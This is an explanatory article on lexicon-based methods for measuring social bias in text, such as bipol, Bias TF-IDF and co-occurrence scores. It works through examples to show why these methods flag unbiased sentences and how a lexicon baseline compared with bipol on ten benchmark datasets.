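# Lexicon-based baselines for measuring social bias in text, and why they flag unbiased sentences

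## What is a lexicon baseline for social bias?

Social bias in text is written prejudice or unfair generalisation for or against a group of people. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, try to measure it partly because language models learn from very large collections of text and can pick up the prejudices in them. A lexicon baseline is about the simplest method they have. A program searches a text for entries in a lexicon, which is a fixed list of words or phrases, often sorted by group, such as "she", "woman" and "wife" under female and "he", "man" and "guy" under male. It counts the matches and turns the counts into a score, without modelling what the sentences say. The method is called a baseline because researchers usually use it as a simple comparison for something more elaborate, typically a model trained on labelled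 examples.

"Women are naturally worse drivers" is a prejudiced generalisation, while "The woman drove to work" only reports a commute. If the word list includes both "woman" and "women", each sentence contains one female term and no male terms, so a method that uses only the matches gives them the same score. Dividing by length doesn't change this, because both sentences are five words long.

The meaning of a high lexicon score depends on what the count represents, and the research literature is inconsistent about this.

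### Mention, representation and prejudice

*Bipol* (Alkhaled, Adewumi and Sabry, 2023) defines social bias as an unbalanced disposition or prejudice for or against a thing, person or group, relative to another, in a way that people deem unfair. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces a pair of Spanish and Catalan test sets, adopts a broader definition, unequal treatment of social groups that arises from historical and structural differences in power, and describes definitions in the field as often imprecise or inconsistent. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". These definitions differ in substance, because finding prejudice requires somebody to judge what a text says about a group, while an asymmetry can exist across a collection even if no sentence in it is prejudiced.

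Mention, representation and prejudice are distinct. A text mentions a group when it refers to it, and a word count detects this fairly well. Representation concerns whether groups come up equally often, or as often as they should. Prejudice concerns what the text claims or assumes about a group.

Measuring representation requires a standard. The usual one is equality, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses by default while allowing others. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) argue that the choice of standard determines what "bias" means. They define social bias as the divergence between observed associations, such as how often texts link "scientist" with women and with men, and a reference set of associations. Suppose that 30 of every 100 passages about scientists link the word to women and 70 link it to men. Their measure adds up the gaps between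 the observed shares and the reference shares. If the reference is an equal split, each gap is 0.2, so the bias is 0.4. The bias falls to zero if the reference is a workforce in which women hold 30% of the scientific jobs.

Neither result shows whether any of the passages is prejudiced. A history of a monastery will name far more men than women and may contain no prejudice. A prejudiced sentence can also represent men and women equally. *Data Bias According to Bipol* (Pagliai, van Boven and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard English test set contains a statement that men are naturally right and that women's role is to follow their lead. The statement names each gender once.

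In a subtler example, Alkhaled and colleagues consider "A nurse should wear her mask as a pre-requisite" biased because it assumes that a nurse is female. They consider "This nurse wears her mask as a pre-requisite" unbiased because it refers to a particular person. The only gendered word in either sentence is "her", and no list of gendered words includes the phrases that distinguish them, "a nurse should" and "this nurse".

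The survey *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) distinguishes distribution-based metrics, which compare how often words for different groups appear, from lexicon-based metrics, which check each word against a list of harmful words or look up a precomputed bias score for it. Classifier-based metrics, in which a trained model scores the text, form a separate category. By these definitions, a baseline that compares counts of "she" and "he" is closer to a distribution-based metric, even if it is called a lexicon baseline. It measures representation, and reading its result as a measure of prejudice is a mistake.

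### Who compiles a lexicon

Researchers have no standard word list for measuring social bias. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words came from. Many papers drew on more than one source. In five, the researchers picked words by hand, usually after reading the texts they wanted to study. Three adapted dictionaries or other existing word resources, six borrowed from psychology and the social sciences, and two used crowdsourcing, where paid online workers propose or rate words. Seven reused lists from earlier bias papers.

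Each source of word lists has a different weakness. Hand selection can produce precise lists, but only if the researchers correct for their own prejudices. Crowdsourcing captures current stereotypes, but sometimes builds them into the list used to measure bias. For example, one published list for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so a study that used it to test whether a text associates women with housework would partly assume the answer. A re-used list has a track record, but on other texts, where its words may have been more frequent or had different meanings.

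The choice of list can also change the result. Antoniak and Mimno took several published lists of female terms and measured how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words in a word embedding, a model that places words used in similar contexts near one another. The lists gave roughly similar results in reviews of romance novels but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography, even though every list was supposed to represent the same group.

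Alkhaled and colleagues, who introduced the metric bipol, built its word lists from Merriam-Webster's thesaurus entries for "female" and "male" and from Wikipedia's lists of ethnic and religious slurs. The English lists hold 76 female and 46 male terms, 84 terms for black and 127 for white people, and 180 Christian, 465 Muslim and 179 Hindu terms. The female list includes "old", "love", "favorite" and "significant", presumably left over from thesaurus phrases such as "old lady" and "significant other". In one tally of matches from the bipol test data, "old" counted as a female term 656 times, compared with 407 times for "woman".

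The lists also mix two different kinds of word. Much of the racial vocabulary consists of slurs, which are at least some evidence of hostility. The gender lists consist mostly of identity terms, which are ordinary words that refer to a group or its members. The Christian list opens with entries such as "Advent" and "Amen", and a match on "Amen" shows only that a text touches on religion.

There are also lists of only hostile words, used mainly to find hate speech. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (Srba, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) describes them as mostly hand-made collections of racial, homophobic and religious slurs. The best known, Hatebase, covers 95 languages. Whether a listed word is hostile still depends on context, since people use some slurs in a friendly way among themselves, and a slur in one language may be harmless in another.

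### Counting words to find a topic

Word counting is much older than research on bias and comes from work on summarizing articles automatically. *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), an IBM research report, describes a program that used the frequency and distribution of an article's words to score the significance of each word and then of each sentence, and printed the top-scoring sentences as an abstract. The idea is that a word an author keeps repeating is probably what the article is about. Term frequency (TF) is how often a word occurs in a text, given as a plain count or as a share of all the words in the text.

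A word's frequency within a document is a poor guide when every document in the collection uses that word. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, studied this problem in three test collections for document search. In one collection of 200 documents, one word stem occurred in 144, so a search on that stem returned most of the collection. Deleting such common words from the searches made retrieval worse, because people needed them to find many of the relevant documents, so Spärck Jones kept them but gave them less weight. A word that occurs in 90 of the 200 documents has weight 2, compared with 7 for a word that occurs in only three.

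This weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF). Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* gives the form most people now use, the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of documents to the number that contain the word. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a document by its IDF, so a word scores high when it is frequent in that document and rare in the others.

Term weights help identify what a document is about. Spärck Jones was explicit that a term's weight depends on how people use it across a collection, not on what it means. This works for search because the searcher reads the results and judges them. Somebody who looks up "women drivers" may want both a column that repeats the stereotype and an accident study that refutes it. When the count itself becomes the bias score, nobody reads the text to check which of the two it is.

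Pagliai and colleagues describe their lexicon baseline as using term frequencies "similarly to TF-IDF". The baseline counts listed words but, unlike TF-IDF, doesn't give rare ones extra weight. Adding that weighting would help a little, because "he" and "she" would count for less and unusual slurs would count for more. But it would also give more weight to "dowager" and "madam", which are on the female list and are rare but not hostile.

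### Why researchers run one anyway

People use word lists partly because they need no training. Pagliai and colleagues, by contrast, needed about six hours per language for each pass through the training data to train the better of their two classifiers, on machines with specialised processors. Word lists are also easy to inspect. As Srba and colleagues point out, anyone can see exactly which word caused a flag, which matters if a flag can lead to punishment. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives the same two reasons, simplicity and interpretability, for the popularity of word lists among NLP practitioners.

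A second reason is that simple methods often match or beat more complex ones. Robertson notes that TF-IDF weighting has proved hard to beat, even for much more carefully worked-out models. Developers of a resource-intensive bias classifier should therefore check whether it improves on counting words.

The comparison can also show what a trained classifier contributes. Bipol first uses a classifier to pick out biased texts, then counts listed words only in those texts. The baseline that Pagliai and colleagues ran beside it uses the same lists and nearly the same counting method, but on every text, so any large difference between the scores comes mainly from the classifier. On ten datasets, the baseline scored between 0.83 and 1.0, while bipol scored between 0.01 and 0.43. Pagliai and colleagues attribute this difference to the baseline's failure to exclude unbiased text. That is plausible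 given how the baseline works, but showing which method is wrong requires texts that people have already labelled, not just the two sets of scores.

### Counting the errors

A lexicon method flags a text when its score passes a chosen cut-off. The simplest rule flags any score above zero. If the texts are already labelled as biased or unbiased, each decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a biased text that the method flags, and a false positive is an unbiased text that it flags. A false negative is a biased text that it misses, and a true negative is an unbiased text that it doesn't flag.

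The counts below come from Alkhaled and colleagues, who tested a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa on 102,011 labelled comments and posts.

| | Labelled biased | Labelled unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,099 (true positives) | 4,976 (false positives) | 25,075 |
| Not flagged | 13,371 (false negatives) | 63,565 (true negatives) | 76,936 |
| Total | 33,470 | 68,541 | 102,011 |

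Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, 20,099 out of 25,075, or 80%. Recall is the share of biased texts that the classifier flagged, 20,099 out of 33,470, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it flagged, 4,976 out of 68,541, or about 7%. This rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 20% here and which Alkhaled and colleagues report as their error rate. The base rate is the share of all the texts that are biased, 33%, and doesn't depend on the method used.

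The labels may not be fully reliable either. Most come from toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alkhaled and colleagues counted a comment as biased if it scored 0.1 or higher. One comment labeled biased this way predicts that Democrats will moan when Alaska's oil dividend runs out. A reader who sees that as ordinary political grumbling would label it unbiased, which would slightly change all the rates.

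Srba and colleagues expect a slur list to have high precision, if it is not too broad, and low recall, because plenty of hateful text contains no slur. But they also cite an earlier study in which human annotators judged only a small percentage of the texts flagged by a lexicon to be hate speech. High precision depends heavily on the list not being too broad. A list broad enough to flag every text would have 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate, and its precision would equal the base rate, the same as flagging texts at random.

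The base rate matters just as much for better methods. Suppose the classifier in the table kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 10,000 sentences, of which only 100 were biased. It would flag about 60 of the biased sentences and about 720 of the 9,900 unbiased ones, so its precision would drop from 80% to about 8%.

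## How does a lexicon turn word counts into a bias score?

Precision and recall describe yes-or-no decisions, but searching a text for words on a list produces only a count of matches. Researchers have to choose a formula that turns the count into a score. Some flag any text with a match. Others compare the counts for two groups, give rare words more weight, or look at which words appear near words for a group. Two formulas can rank the same sentences in opposite orders, even when they use the same list.

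### Flagging any match

The simplest formula is a flag:

flag(x) = 1 if text x contains at least one listed term, otherwise 0

A collection's score is the share of its texts with a flag of 1, so a set of 1,000 comments in which 300 contain a listed word scores 0.3.

Even counting words requires deciding what qualifies as a match. A program that looks for the letters "he" will also find them in "the" and "she". In the tally of matches that Alkhaled and colleagues published for their metric bipol, each term has a space on either side, presumably to prevent this. But matching whole words misses other forms of a word unless they are listed too. The tally has entries for "woman" and "man" but none for "women" or "men", so "Women are naturally worse drivers" would match nothing on the gender lists.

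Developers also use flags to discard text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, removed every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad words", whatever the rest of the page was about.

A page with one listed word and a page with 50 both get a flag of 1. A long page also has more chances to contain a match than a short one.

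### The imbalance ratio

Bipol's lexicon step uses a ratio instead. For each axis, such as gender or race, the program adds up the matches for each group and computes

imbalance ratio = |a − c| / d

Here a and c are the two largest group totals, and d is the total for all groups on that axis. A text with three female terms and one male term scores |3 − 1| / 4 = 0.5. The program averages the ratios across axes to get a score for the text, then averages those scores across texts. In bipol, this step applies only to texts that a classifier has already labeled biased, but the calculation works on any text.

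Unlike a flag, the ratio can be zero for a text full of listed words if the groups balance. With three groups, only the two largest totals enter the numerator, so a text can score 0 even when one group is missing. A text with two Christian terms, two Muslim terms and no Hindu terms scores |2 − 2| / 4 = 0, while one with three Christian terms, one Muslim term and one Hindu term scores |3 − 1| / 5 = 0.4.

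The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a text with only male terms and a text with only female terms both score 1. Alkhaled and colleagues acknowledge that bipol doesn't separate bias in favour of a group from bias against it. The score also doesn't show which group's terms dominate, so a reader has to check the tally, where "he" has 6,361 matches and "she" has 1,554.

The published formula is also undefined when a text has no terms for one of the axes, such as religion, because the ratio for that axis is zero divided by zero. Suppose a text contains the word "her" and no other listed term. It scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, if the program counts the race and religion axes as zeros, and 1 if the program leaves them out. Alkhaled and colleagues report averages of about 0.92 for this step on their largest dataset, which suggests that they leave empty axes out. If they counted empty axes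 as zeros, nearly every text would have to be lopsided on gender, race and religion at once to produce averages that high.

### Bias TF-IDF

The ratio gives every match the same weight. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring South Asian Biases in Large Language Models*, give more weight to rarer terms. They wanted to find stereotypes in what a language model writes about South Asian men and women. They combined two religions, two genders, four marital statuses and three categories for number of children into 48 identities, such as a widowed Hindu woman with one child. They asked mT0-xxl, an open multilingual model, to write to-do lists, descriptions of hobbies and values, and stories about each identity in ten languages, then translated the results into English.

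The lexicon began with 301 terms from research literature, much of it on marriage, childbearing and gender roles in South Asia. Adding 41 terms by hand and finding synonyms with software brought the total to 923. Each term is linked to one or more identities. For example, "submissive" is linked to women, "breadwinner" to men and "barren" to married people without children.

Their score, Bias TF-IDF, uses three formulas:

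TF(t, d) = number of times term t occurs in document d / number of words in d

IDF(t) = log((N + 1) / (df(t) + 1)) + 1

score(d) = sum of TF(t, d) × IDF(t) over all matched terms

N is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain the term. Rinki and colleagues pool all the text for one identity and one task into a single document, so every story about a given identity goes into the same document. With 48 identities and three tasks, N is 144. If each language has its own set of documents, each document contains about 66 generated texts on average.

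As in ordinary TF-IDF, the IDF part gives less weight to terms that occur in more documents. With natural logarithms, a term that occurs in all 144 documents has weight 1, a term in half of them has weight 1.7, and a term in only one has weight 5.3.

The added 1s inside the logarithm have the same effect as an extra document containing every term once. This prevents division by zero, according to the documentation for *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer* in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The 1 added outside the logarithm keeps terms that occur in every document in the score. In the plain version of IDF, log(N / df), those terms have a weight of zero.

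IDF still can't correct for meaning, as two of Rinki and colleagues' examples of high-scoring terms show. One text, generated in Bengali, says that the most important thing for Hindu women is to keep the house successful, clean and tidy. The matched term is "clean", and the sentence is a plain generalisation about women. The other text, generated in Urdu, is a story about a divorced Muslim man, and the matched term is "fight", from a line about a fight with his second wife. That line describes an event in the plot and doesn't generalise about divorced men, though it might be part of a pattern if the model writes about divorced men fighting much more often than other men.

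The final score has no fixed maximum. In one example, the terms "rude", "lonely" and "strict" have TF-IDF values of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.13, which add up to a document score of 0.45. The average score for women in to-do lists in the Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, is 0.307. Since weights run from 1 to 5.3, lexicon terms could make up from about 6% to 31% of the words in those documents.

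### Why praise raises the score

Rinki and colleagues deliberately included both positive and negative terms in the lexicon, because a stereotype can be flattering. The terms for married people include "happy", "honest" and "loving", and those for men include "confident" and "ambitious". If a model writes about love and happiness when a character is married and about loneliness when he is single, a list of only negative terms would not capture the link between marriage and happiness.

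A high score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate hostility. Married people have the highest average score of any marital status in Indo-Aryan to-do lists, 0.206, and Rinki and colleagues say this often comes from positive associations. Single people come second, at 0.173, which the researchers attribute to negative associations. Someone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that the model is somewhat harsher on married people.

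The score is more useful for finding which words are associated with each identity. The top terms included "housewife" for Hindu women in to-do lists, "isolate" for single Muslim mothers in stories and "lonely" for single men. Since the prompts differ only in the identity, a consistent difference in vocabulary is decent evidence that the model associates a word with a group, even if many individual uses are innocent.

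That argument only works if the program searches for the same words in every document, and it apparently doesn't. The formula sums over a different set of terms for each identity. Female identities have between 234 and 376 terms each, while male identities have between 139 and 239, a difference that Rinki and colleagues attribute to gaps in the existing literature. The terms for women include "cook", "clean", "laundry" and "dishes", and the terms for men include "repair", "grocery", "bill" and "car". If the model gave a man and a woman the same list of chores, with more cooking and cleaning than car repairs, the woman's document would score higher.

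In the Indo-Aryan to-do lists, women average 0.307 and men 0.043. This sevenfold gap is too large to come from the length of the lists alone, but a few very common household words could account for a large part of it. Scoring all the documents against one shared list would show how much those words contribute.

Words from the prompt can also inflate a score. Rinki and colleagues excluded "value" from the hobbies task, where the prompt mentioned personal values. They kept "home" in the stories, although the prompts set some of the stories at home, and it was among the top terms for some divorced, single and widowed characters.

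They also used the score to test whether a model can remove bias from its own writing. They asked the model to edit each text, giving it either a general instruction or one that named marital status, children, gender and religion. With the more specific instruction, the average score for to-do lists fell from 0.125 to 0.100 in the Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu, but only from 0.177 to 0.174 in the Indo-Aryan ones. A score could drop because the model removed a stereotype, or because it replaced a listed word with an unlisted synonym or cut some praise.

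People would have to read the texts to decide between these explanations. Rinki and colleagues report manually checking the quality of the edited texts and of the translations. For the translations, they checked 10 to 20 random samples per language, or 100 to 200 from a dataset of about 94,600 entries. They don't report asking anybody whether high-scoring texts are more biased than low-scoring ones, and they leave expert validation of the lexicon to future work. They acknowledge limits of the method, including that it can't detect shifts in meaning from context. One text they cite says that a Muslim man who is childless after marriage is expected to have few interests. The lexicon has terms for married men without children, such as "defective", but none for this stereotype about a divorced man, which they hadn't found in the literature.

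### Four sentences about a nurse

The two earlier sentences about a nurse's mask come from a set of four that Alkhaled and colleagues use to illustrate what a bias metric should do. They consider only "A nurse should wear her mask as a pre-requisite" biased. The flag, the ratio and Bias TF-IDF give the four sentences the following scores when the word list contains only "his" and "her".

| Sentence | Judged biased? | Flag | Imbalance ratio | Bias TF-IDF |
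|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse should wear her mask as a pre-requisite. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Veronica, a nurse, wears her mask as a pre-requisite. | No | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| This nurse wears her mask as a pre-requisite. | No | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| A nurse should wear his or her mask as a pre-requisite. | No | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The flag marks all four sentences, giving one true positive and three false positives. The ratio correctly gives the "his or her" sentence a zero, since |1 − 1| / 2 = 0, but gives the other three the maximum score.

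For Bias TF-IDF, treat each sentence as a document, so N is 4. "Her" occurs in all four sentences and has an IDF of log(5/5) + 1 = 1. "His" occurs in one and has an IDF of log(5/2) + 1, or about 1.92. The "A nurse should wear her mask" sentence and the sentence about Veronica each have nine words, one of which is "her", so each scores 1/9, or 0.11. The "This nurse" sentence scores slightly more, 1/8, only because it is one word shorter. The "his or her" sentence has 11 words and scores (1 + 1.92) / 11, or 0.27.

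The "his or her" sentence was written to avoid assuming a gender, but it gets the highest score of the four. Part of the reason is that it contains two listed words. Without IDF weighting, it would still score highest, at 2/11, or 0.18. IDF weighting raises the score to 0.27 because "his" is rare in this small collection. With plain IDF, "her" would have weight zero, so the three sentences whose only listed word is "her" would score 0 and the "his or her" sentence would score 0.13.

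This is a harsh test of Bias TF-IDF, which Rinki and colleagues designed for large pooled documents rather than single sentences. In a large collection, "his" would be about as common as "her", so their weights would be nearly equal. Pooling makes the weights more stable, but it doesn't help distinguish "a nurse should" from "this nurse".

Whether the ratio is zero also depends on which words are listed. The male terms that Alkhaled and colleagues print include "he" and "him" but not "his", while the female terms include "her", which is both the object and the possessive form. With those lists, the "his or her" sentence has one female match and no male matches, so its ratio is 1.

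Even with a complete list, a zero shows only that the counts are equal. "His job is to earn and her job is to cook" also has 11 words, one "his" and one "her". With the same weights, it scores 1, 0 and 0.27, the same as the even-handed nurse sentence.

### Words that appear near a group's words

These formulas score the listed words. Another approach uses the list to locate mentions of a group and then counts the other words nearby. If "doctor" appears near "he" more often than near "she", the text associates doctors with men, even if no sentence states that doctors are men.

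Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, score each word w by comparing how often it occurs near female words, f, and male words, m:

bias(w) = log(P(w | f) / P(w | m))

They define P(w | g), for either gender g, as

P(w | g) = [c(w, g) / Σ c(wᵢ, g)] / [c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ)]

where c(w, g) is the number of times w occurs near words of gender g, c(g) is the number of those gendered words, and the sums run over words in the text. If the sum in the first bracket covers both genders, as in an ordinary conditional probability, most of this cancels:

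bias(w) = log([c(w, f) / c(f)] / [c(w, m) / c(m)])

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 female words and 4,000 male words, and "nurse" occurs near 30 of the female words and 40 of the male ones. The rates are 3% and 1%, so the score is log(3), or 1.1. A positive score means the word leans female, as "nurse" does here even though it occurs near more male words than female ones. If "doctor" occurs near 20 female words and 160 male words, the rates are 2% and 4%, and the score is log(0.5), or −0.7. Dividing by the number of words of each gender corrects for the imbalance in many collections, which contain far more male words than female ones. The formula would correct for this imbalance twice if the sum covered each gender separately.

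The score also depends on how "near" is defined. Bordia and Bowman used two definitions. One counts the ten words on each side equally. The other has no cut-off but gives each word 95% of the weight of the next closer word. They then averaged the scores, ignoring the sign. In the Penn Treebank, a standard collection that includes news articles, the average was 0.83 with the ten-word window and 3.81 with the unlimited one. A word that scores 0.83 is about 2.3 times as frequent near one gender's words as near the other's, and a word that scores 3.81 is about 45 times as frequent. In a sample of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, the two averages were 0.72 and 0.77. Each comparison uses the same texts, so the choice of window alone can change the average score more than fourfold or hardly at all.

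The averages also can't fall to zero in practice. A word that occurs three times near gendered words can't split evenly between them, and because the average ignores signs, these chance imbalances add up rather than cancel out. This matters less when researchers compare two texts of similar size and kind. Bordia and Bowman trained small language models on their texts and compared the models' output with those texts. The model trained on the CNN and Daily Mail articles produced text with an average of 0.51, against 0.72 for the articles.

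A variant in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) uses a list of 223 gendered word pairs and treats every other word as neutral. Any word outside the pairs that appears mostly with words for one gender for biological reasons, as "pregnant" does, would count towards the bias score.

### The FineWeb analysis

Penedo and colleagues used TF-IDF for a similar purpose on FineWeb, a collection of web text with about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They took a sample of about 10 billion tokens and built a vocabulary of all the words that occur at least twice. They chose a few group terms for each axis, such as "man", "woman" and "non-binary" for gender, and found every document that contains a given term. They computed the TF-IDF of the other words in those documents, subtracted an average, and kept the words that stood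 out. The figures in their tables match an average across the group terms on the same axis.

For "god", the values are 0.018 in documents with "man", 0.012 with "woman" and 0.003 with "non-binary". The average is 0.011, so "god" gets a score of 0.007 for "man". For "dating", the value is 0.212 in documents with "jewish", against an average of 0.143 across six religious terms, so the score is 0.069. Other words that stand out for "jewish" include "singles", "online" and "site", so the association probably comes from advertising for dating websites. The association is real, and a developer might want to know about it before training a model, but it is weak evidence of prejudice against Jewish people.

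The scores also depend on which groups are compared. Penedo and colleagues list "police" and "said" among the words associated with "man", although "police" has a value of 0.014 for "man" and 0.012 for "woman", and "said" has 0.022 for both. These words stand out for "man" mainly because much lower values for "non-binary" reduce the average. If only "man" and "woman" were compared, "said" would score zero.

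Penedo and colleagues conclude that the associations for gender, religion and age are not strong, and that the most skewed ones link religious terms to dating. They also find that "man" is much more common than "woman" in the sample, a difference in representation that can be measured without an association score.

### What the counts leave out

The flag, the imbalance ratio and Bias TF-IDF depend only on how many times each word occurs, so shuffling the words of a text doesn't change them. Co-occurrence scores use some information about the distance between words, but counting words in a window still doesn't represent how they relate to each other. These formulas therefore leave out several things that people rely on to recognise prejudice.

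Word counts don't capture who a sentence describes. "The man insulted the woman" and "The woman insulted the man" contain the same words. A listed word may also not refer to a person, as in "blind date" or "Asian cuisine". Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, trained a separate model to sort out such cases before counting anything. Even among human annotators, agreement on a small set of terms was only moderate to fairly good, at roughly 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

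Negation barely changes the score. "Women are worse drivers" and "Women are not worse drivers" get the same flag and the same ratio. Bias TF-IDF scores the denial slightly lower, but only because "not" makes the sentence longer, and "Women are much worse drivers" would get the same reduction. Udagawa and colleagues give a similar pair from real web text. One sentence says that not every white person is racist, and the other reports that three white men made racist comments while assaulting somebody. Both contain "white" and "racist", so each adds one to a co-occurrence count.

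Quotation has the same effect. A news story that quotes a politician's slur to report the backlash may repeat it more often than the politician did.

Generalisation is the hardest to patch, because English mostly expresses it through plurals and words that don't refer to any group, such as "a", "should" and "always". A lexicon could include a phrase such as "a nurse should wear her", but it would need similar entries for every occupation and verb. A shorter phrase such as "women are" would cover more cases, but it would also match "women are half of the population".

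To recover some of this information, Udagawa and colleagues added a classifier for regard, meaning whether a sentence portrays the group positively, negatively or neutrally. Their initial score, similar to Bordia and Bowman's frequency ratio, divided a word's frequency in sentences about one group by its average frequency across groups. For "arab", the top words by this score were mostly names and nationalities, such as "palestinian" and "lebanese", which reveal nothing about stereotypes. Their revised score is high only if a word is both unusually frequent with the group and unusually likely to appear in sentences with a given regard. The top negative words for "arab" then included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the top positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality".

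They checked both scores against SeeGULL, a published list of stereotypes, for 53 nationalities. The top 500 words by frequency alone included 16% of the listed stereotypes of one polarity (favourable or unfavourable) and 25% of the other. Adding regard, a score from a model trained to judge sentences, raised these figures to 25% and 47%, but the top 500 words still missed more than half of the listed stereotypes.

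## What happened when a lexicon baseline was run on ten standard datasets?

Pagliai and colleagues scored ten datasets for bias, in five languages, that researchers use to train and compare language models. They used bipol and a lexicon baseline with the same word lists. The baseline scored every dataset far higher than bipol did, and they concluded that it greatly overestimates bias. That is almost certainly right if we read the baseline's score as the amount of bias in a dataset. But the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores measure different things and none of the datasets has human labels for bias.

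### How bipol combines a classifier with word counts

Bipol is the product of two numbers:

bipol = b_c × b_s

The first, b_c, is the share of texts that a trained classifier flags as biased. The second, b_s, is the average imbalance ratio of the flagged texts. If the classifier flags 100 texts out of 1,000 and their average ratio is 0.9, bipol is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Bipol reaches 1 only if the classifier flags every text and every text is completely lopsided.

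Alkhaled and colleagues put the classifier first so that a sentence wouldn't count as biased just because it contains a group word. They acknowledge that b_c would be more accurate if it counted only true positives. That would require labels, which most datasets don't have, so they count every flag and report the classifier's error rate next to the score.

The formula has an exception when b_s is zero. Bipol then equals b_c, presumably so that biased texts with no listed words still produce a score above zero. Oddly, this means that if 10% of texts are flagged, lowering b_s from 0.01 to zero raises the bipol score a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1.

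The lexicon baseline, which drops the classifier, is roughly what bipol would give if its classifier flagged everything.

### Training the classifier

The classifier was trained on the multi-axes bias dataset (MAB), which Alkhaled and colleagues assembled from two existing collections. Most of its 1,946,975 texts are from Jigsaw, a set of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The rest are from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which includes posts rated for offensiveness from Reddit joke forums, Twitter, and the hate sites Gab and Stormfront.

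In both collections, a rating of 0.1 out of 1 is enough for a text to count as biased. Alkhaled and colleagues defend this low threshold partly on the grounds that as many as 4,936 people rated some comments. A score of 0.1 could then represent about 494 people, and they thought it wrong to dismiss that many. But they also report that comments had three to ten raters on average. With ten raters, a comment counts as biased if one person rates it 1 and the others rate it 0.

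They also argue that a higher threshold would leave even fewer biased examples, which already make up only 31% of MAB. That is a reasonable concern when training a classifier, but the number of biased examples doesn't affect whether the labels are correct.

Toxicity also differs from social bias. An earlier study from the same group, *Multi-axes Evaluation of Bias with Explainability in Benchmark Datasets* by Adewumi, Södergren and colleagues (2023), reproduces a joke from MAB that nine out of ten people enjoy bullying. The joke is in bad taste and MAB labels it biased, but it isn't about any social group.

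For the other four languages, the researchers used versions of MAB machine-translated from English. Pagliai and colleagues checked the Italian, Dutch and German versions by translating random samples back. Translation can change the words that matter for measuring bias. MAB replaces people's names with the placeholder "PERSON", and one English comment tells women that PERSON taught them better. In the Swedish version, the placeholder has become "han" ("he").

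Pagliai and colleagues trained two multilingual models, mT5-small and mBERT-base, on each version and compared them by macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for biased and unbiased texts. On the validation data, mT5 scored 0.787 in English and about 0.768 in the other languages. mBERT scored only 0.418 in English. Labelling every text unbiased would score 0.406, so mBERT had learned almost nothing, and they used mT5 for the rest of the study. Of the English texts that mT5 flagged, 26% were labelled "unbiased", compared with 26% to 28% in the other languages.

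The word lists also differ a lot between languages. The English lists have more than 1,100 terms on three axes. The Italian, Dutch, German and Swedish lists have 54 terms each, with 17 per gender, 10 each for black and white people, and none for religion. In Swedish, three of the ten terms for black people are also among the ten for white people, including "sosse", which the researchers describe as a political slur. A text whose only racial term is one of these three gets a ratio of zero on the race axis, because each match counts once for each group.

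### The scores

Six of the ten datasets are English and belong to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two widely used sets of language-understanding tests. CB (CommitmentBank) and MNLI test whether one text follows from another, and QNLI tests whether a text answers a question. CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and ReCoRD tests reading comprehension. The other four are Italian question-answering passages (SQuAD), Dutch sentences for judging similarity (STSB), German news articles (GNAD10) and a Swedish version of CB.

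Pagliai and colleagues scored the first 1,000 texts of each training set, or all the texts for CB and ReCoRD, which had only about 250 and 620.

| Dataset | Share flagged (b_c) | Lexicon step on flagged texts (b_s) | Bipol | Lexicon baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (English) | 0.096 | 0.875 | 0.084 | 0.880 |
| CoLA (English) | 0.101 | 0.943 | 0.095 | 0.958 |
| ReCoRD (English) | 0.094 | 0.852 | 0.025 | 0.829 |
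| MRPC (English) | 0.048 | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.957 |
| MNLI (English) | 0.063 | 0.833 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| QNLI (English) | 0.030 | 0.933 | 0.028 | 0.945 |
| SQuAD (Italian) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| STSB (Dutch) | 0.435 | 0.992 | 0.432 | 0.987 |
| GNAD10 (German) | 0.049 | 0.502 | 0.025 | 1 |
| CB (Swedish) | 0.080 | 0.938 | 0.075 | 0.970 |

Pagliai and colleagues print a score of 0.025 for ReCoRD, but 0.094 × 0.852 is about 0.080, so either the score or one of its factors is wrong. Adewumi and colleagues have a similar error in a row for CB, where the printed score is 0.074 but 0.0316 × 0.881 is about 0.028. The printed share is almost certainly the mistake there, since 3.16% of CB's 250 texts would be 7.9 texts. A share of 0.084, or 21 texts, would give 0.074. Neither error changes the overall result, since 0.080 is still about a tenth of the baseline's score for ReCoRD.

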